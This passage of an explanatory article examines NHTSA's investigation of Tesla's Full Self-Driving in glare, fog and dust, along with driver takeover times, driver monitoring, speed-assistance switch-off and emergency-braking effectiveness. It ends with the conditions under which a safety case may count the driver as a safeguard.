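### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

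The most detailed public evidence on the first two steps comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver supervises.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The car killed a pedestrian in one of these crashes.

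On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. It must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, one fatal and two with injuries, and the agency was examining six more incidents.

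The investigation concerns what Tesla calls its degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that is meant to recognise when the cameras see too poorly and alert the driver. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the monitor that should have caught its error therefore failed together, as in the earlier fog example.

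Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had received the update, and its concerns cover both the original and the updated version.

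Opening an engineering analysis does not mean NHTSA has found a defect in the cars, and the agency can close one without seeking a recall. The nine crashes also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Investigators selected them because something had gone wrong, so the sample leaves out every drive on which the driver received a warning and took over. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly.

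### What the regulator asked Tesla

The missing numbers are among the things that the agency requested on 2 July 2026. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks for the distance driven each month with FSD and without it, which would supply the denominator for a crash rate. It also asks how much time passes at each stage:

- from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it;
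- from recognition until the alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

The agency also asks about the quality of the alerts. It wants the number of correct and false detections for two versions of the monitor, and any studies of how fast drivers react. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

In one question, NHTSA asked Tesla about changes it had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its answer, six weeks after the original deadline. At the start of December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

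Tesla's answers to NHTSA would best show whether the warnings come in time, but outsiders may never see them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that publishing an earlier set would help competitors. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that a later answer had no public version.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when needed. Its owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog as conditions that can significantly degrade performance.

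The company also says it has dealt with glare. In the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance. Elon Musk has described the method as using the sensor's raw signal instead of the processed picture. This could preserve detail that the image signal processor discards. It could not recover the digits in the winter-sun example, which were lost when the sensor itself saturated, and it would do little against fog.

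Tesla has claimed more for FSD in its public statements than in its manual. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when fog appears. Nobody has shown that the statements contributed to the nine crashes, although the agency says the drivers may not have known that the system couldn't handle the conditions or that they had to intervene.

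### How far the car travels before the driver responds

At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to respond covers 83 metres before braking. At the braking rate used earlier, the car needs another 48 metres to stop on a dry road. The last two columns of the table show how slowly the car would have to be going to stop in time if the driver gets no warning until an obstacle emerges from the fog.

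| Response time | Distance before braking at 100 km/h | Total stopping distance at 100 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 100 m | Within 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 m | 76 m | 118 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | 132 m | 82 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 167 m | 215 m | 52 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | 326 m | 34 km/h | 17 km/h |

The Japanese framework uses a visibility of 50 metres as the limit for closing roads. At that visibility, a car travelling at 100 km/h would reach the obstacle before a driver with a three-second response touched the brake. A warning about the obstacle would come too late however well the monitor worked, so the system has to warn about the fog itself, before or as the car enters it.

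The same time limit applies to glare. Suppose a car comes round a bend at 100 km/h into low sun, with a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead. The driver has to start braking within the first 152 metres, or about five and a half seconds. If the driver takes three seconds to respond to an alert, the system has two and a half seconds to recognise the glare and sound it. A driver who takes six seconds to respond will hit the vehicle even if the alert is instantaneous.

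Three seconds is a reasonable average for the time drivers need to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone, and when the warning included a sound or vibration. The missing chime in Tesla's alert therefore matters, because a driver who is looking away may not notice a yellow message on a screen. However, drivers can learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often.

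The drivers who are slowest to take over matter most here, and an average doesn't show how long they take. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. People react faster when they see danger, so these times are longer than they would be in a visible emergency. But a driver in haze who cannot yet see the stopped car may feel no urgency either.

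Takeover studies don't match driver assistance exactly, because many of them let people look away from the road until a clear request comes, as at level 3. Drivers who are watching the road, as they should be at level 2, can respond faster. But in several of the Tesla crashes, the driver got no timely request. The studies also tend to stop timing when the driver touches a pedal or turns the wheel, and it may take longer to understand the scene and choose the right action.

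### Looking at the road is not enough

An experiment at Volvo Cars shows that drivers can appear attentive and still fail to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track while it drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a bag. Twenty-one people, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it.

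Some of the drivers received reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Others received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Neither measure prevented the crashes. The researchers concluded that many drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. A warning system that checks only where people look would have rated these drivers as attentive.

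Drivers also pay less attention the longer they use these systems. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 20 volunteers cars with assistance systems for a month. Those with a system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Among regular users in a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Tesla Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. The design and marketing of a system, or the kind of person who buys it, may therefore make a large difference.

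These results pose a problem for manufacturers, because improving the camera can make the driver a less reliable backup. Drivers stay alert when the camera fails every few kilometres, but if it fails only once a year, they get little practice at catching its mistakes and are likely to relax.

### Monitoring the driver

Manufacturers try to prevent this by monitoring drivers and warning those who look away. Tesla mainly uses a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to the manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The car can still check for force on the steering wheel, but that does not show where the driver is looking.

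Low sun alone can make the front camera and the driver-monitoring camera fail at the same time. It blinds the front camera, and it leads drivers to put on sunglasses, which may hide their eyes from the monitoring camera. In the ISO 21448 example of a driver-monitoring camera, by contrast, two separate conditions had to coincide.

According to the release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla has made visual monitoring available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but less strict in the faster driving profiles. The distances in the table above suggest that monitoring should be stricter at higher speeds, because the car travels farther during each second of inattention.

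Stricter monitoring may not prevent crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the safeguards of Autopilot, its older assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

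Weak safeguards like Tesla's are common. When IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems in 2024, it judged 11 "poor" and only one "acceptable". The ratings covered driver monitoring, the type and timing of alerts, and the car's response when the driver ignores them.

A warning about poor visibility also does not help drivers catch errors that have other causes. NHTSA is separately investigating 58 reported incidents in which cars with FSD engaged broke traffic laws, for instance by driving through red lights. If the system does not detect its mistake, the driver has to notice it without a warning.

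### Drivers who switch speed assistance off

A wrong speed limit on an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) display is not an emergency, and the driver usually has time to read the sign and correct for the error. The main problem is that these errors annoy drivers.

A driver who keeps to the limit hears only false speed warnings. If the limit changes 20 times on the way to work, the car misreads 10% of the changes, and half of those readings are too low, this driver hears one false warning per trip. EU law lets drivers switch ISA off but requires it to come back on each time they start the car, so many drivers must decide every morning whether to switch it off again.

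Data on how many drivers switch ISA off, and why, are scarce. The closest good evidence comes from lane systems in the United States. When IIHS researchers inspected cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service, front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, while lane warning or lane keeping was on in only 51%. Drivers apparently accept a function that rarely activates more readily than one that often interrupts them. The count does not show how many of the interruptions were errors, since someone who changes lanes without signalling will find correct warnings irritating too.

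The same is true of speed. In British trials of a limiter that drivers could override, researchers at the University of Leeds found that the drivers who would benefit most from it overrode it most. The share of cars with ISA switched on can therefore be misleading. Suppose 20 drivers out of 100 do all the speeding, and 15 of them switch ISA off. ISA is still on in 85% of the cars, but three quarters of its potential benefit is lost.

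False warnings make this worse because they give every driver a good reason to switch ISA off. A safety case for ISA therefore needs measurements of how often drivers keep it on, including drivers who often speed.

### Crashes that imperfect cameras prevent

None of this means that assistance is useless unless the camera is nearly perfect. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes although its perception is often poor, as studies of police-reported crashes in the United States show. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared cars that had the function with similar cars that did not:

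| Type of crash | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead (AEB with forward collision warning, 2017) | 50% |
| Car hits a pedestrian, all conditions (2022) | 27% |
| Pedestrian, daylight | 32% |
| Pedestrian, dawn, dusk or night with street lighting | 33% |
| Pedestrian, dark road without lighting | No measurable effect |
| Pedestrian, speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No measurable effect |

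A partnership between manufacturers and NHTSA reported in 2025 that AEB had cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. It estimated a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. The two pedestrian figures cover different crashes and cars, so the benefit for pedestrians is less certain than the benefit for rear-end crashes. Comparisons like these also cannot fully rule out that buyers who choose safety equipment are more careful drivers.

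The zero benefit on unlit roads agrees with the track tests, in which many systems failed to stop for a dummy at night. It also limits the argument that some help is better than none. Drivers most need help on unlit roads because they see badly there, but the camera also works poorly in the dark and so helps them least.

AEB can still halve rear-end crashes because it intervenes only after the driver has failed. If it misses half of those emergencies, preventing crashes in the other half is still a gain, provided that false braking does not cause too many new crashes and drivers do not become careless.

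With continuous steering and speed control, the driver becomes the backup for the camera. Suppose 1,000 situations require braking. An unassisted driver misses one of them. An assistance system handles 990 and misses ten, which the driver then has to catch. If the driver misses one in ten of those, the result is one crash, exactly as without the system. If the driver misses two in ten, the system has doubled the number of crashes. Assistance reduces crashes only if

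*m × q < h*

where *m* is the share of situations that the camera misses, *q* is the share of those that the supervising driver also misses, and *h* is the share that an unassisted driver would miss.

Fog makes this harder to satisfy because the driver has to be more reliable when visibility is worst. If an unassisted driver misses five situations in 1,000 in fog and the camera misses 200, the supervising driver can miss at most 2.5% of those 200 to do no worse than the unassisted driver, compared with 10% in clear air.

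Real-world evidence fits this difference. In 2024 IIHS reported that it found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by functions such as AEB. A manufacturer therefore cannot cite AEB's good record to support a claim about a system that steers for an hour, although the finding does not prove that partial automation causes harm.

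### When a driver may count as a safeguard

A safety case may count the driver as a safeguard against a particular camera failure if the manufacturer has shown four things for the conditions in which that failure occurs:

- The driver can notice the failure, either directly or through a warning that does not depend on the same blinded camera.
- Enough time remains for slow drivers as well as average ones.
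- People still respond after weeks of trouble-free use.
- The function is switched on, and its monitoring works, for the drivers whom the claim covers.

ISO 26262 classes a hazard as C2 if at least 90% of drivers can control it, and as C1 if at least 99% can. By the same arithmetic as for signs, testing 29 drivers would show 90% with 95% confidence if they all coped, and testing 299 would show 99%. The standard's guidance mentions a test with 20 drivers, which supports a claim of only about 85% at the same confidence. In the Volvo experiment, 72% of the drivers avoided the object, so that failure would count as C3, difficult to control.

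A convincing test would resemble the Volvo experiment, with the triggering condition added. The testers would recruit ordinary owners who had used the system for at least a month and would not tell them what to expect. Each owner would drive on a closed track, towards low sun or into artificial fog, and meet a soft copy of a stopped car that the system failed to detect. Only each person's first surprise would count, because Zhang and colleagues found that people who have experienced one takeover respond faster to the next. A second group would drive the same route without assistance, to measure *h*.

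Whether the driver can cover what the camera misses depends on the function. A driver can plausibly guard against a wrong speed limit on a display, though less so if ISA also controls the car's speed. When AEB misses a pedestrian on an unlit road, the driver has already failed to react and can't be counted on as a backup. For a steering system in glare or fog, the Tesla crashes and the Volvo experiment are reasons to make the manufacturer show that drivers will intervene in time.

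If the drivers fail the test, the manufacturer can still give them more time by having the car slow down as soon as it detects poor visibility. With a three-second response, a car needs 132 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only 67 metres from 60 km/h. The lower speed helps even drivers who respond slowly, but the system still has to detect the fog or glare.
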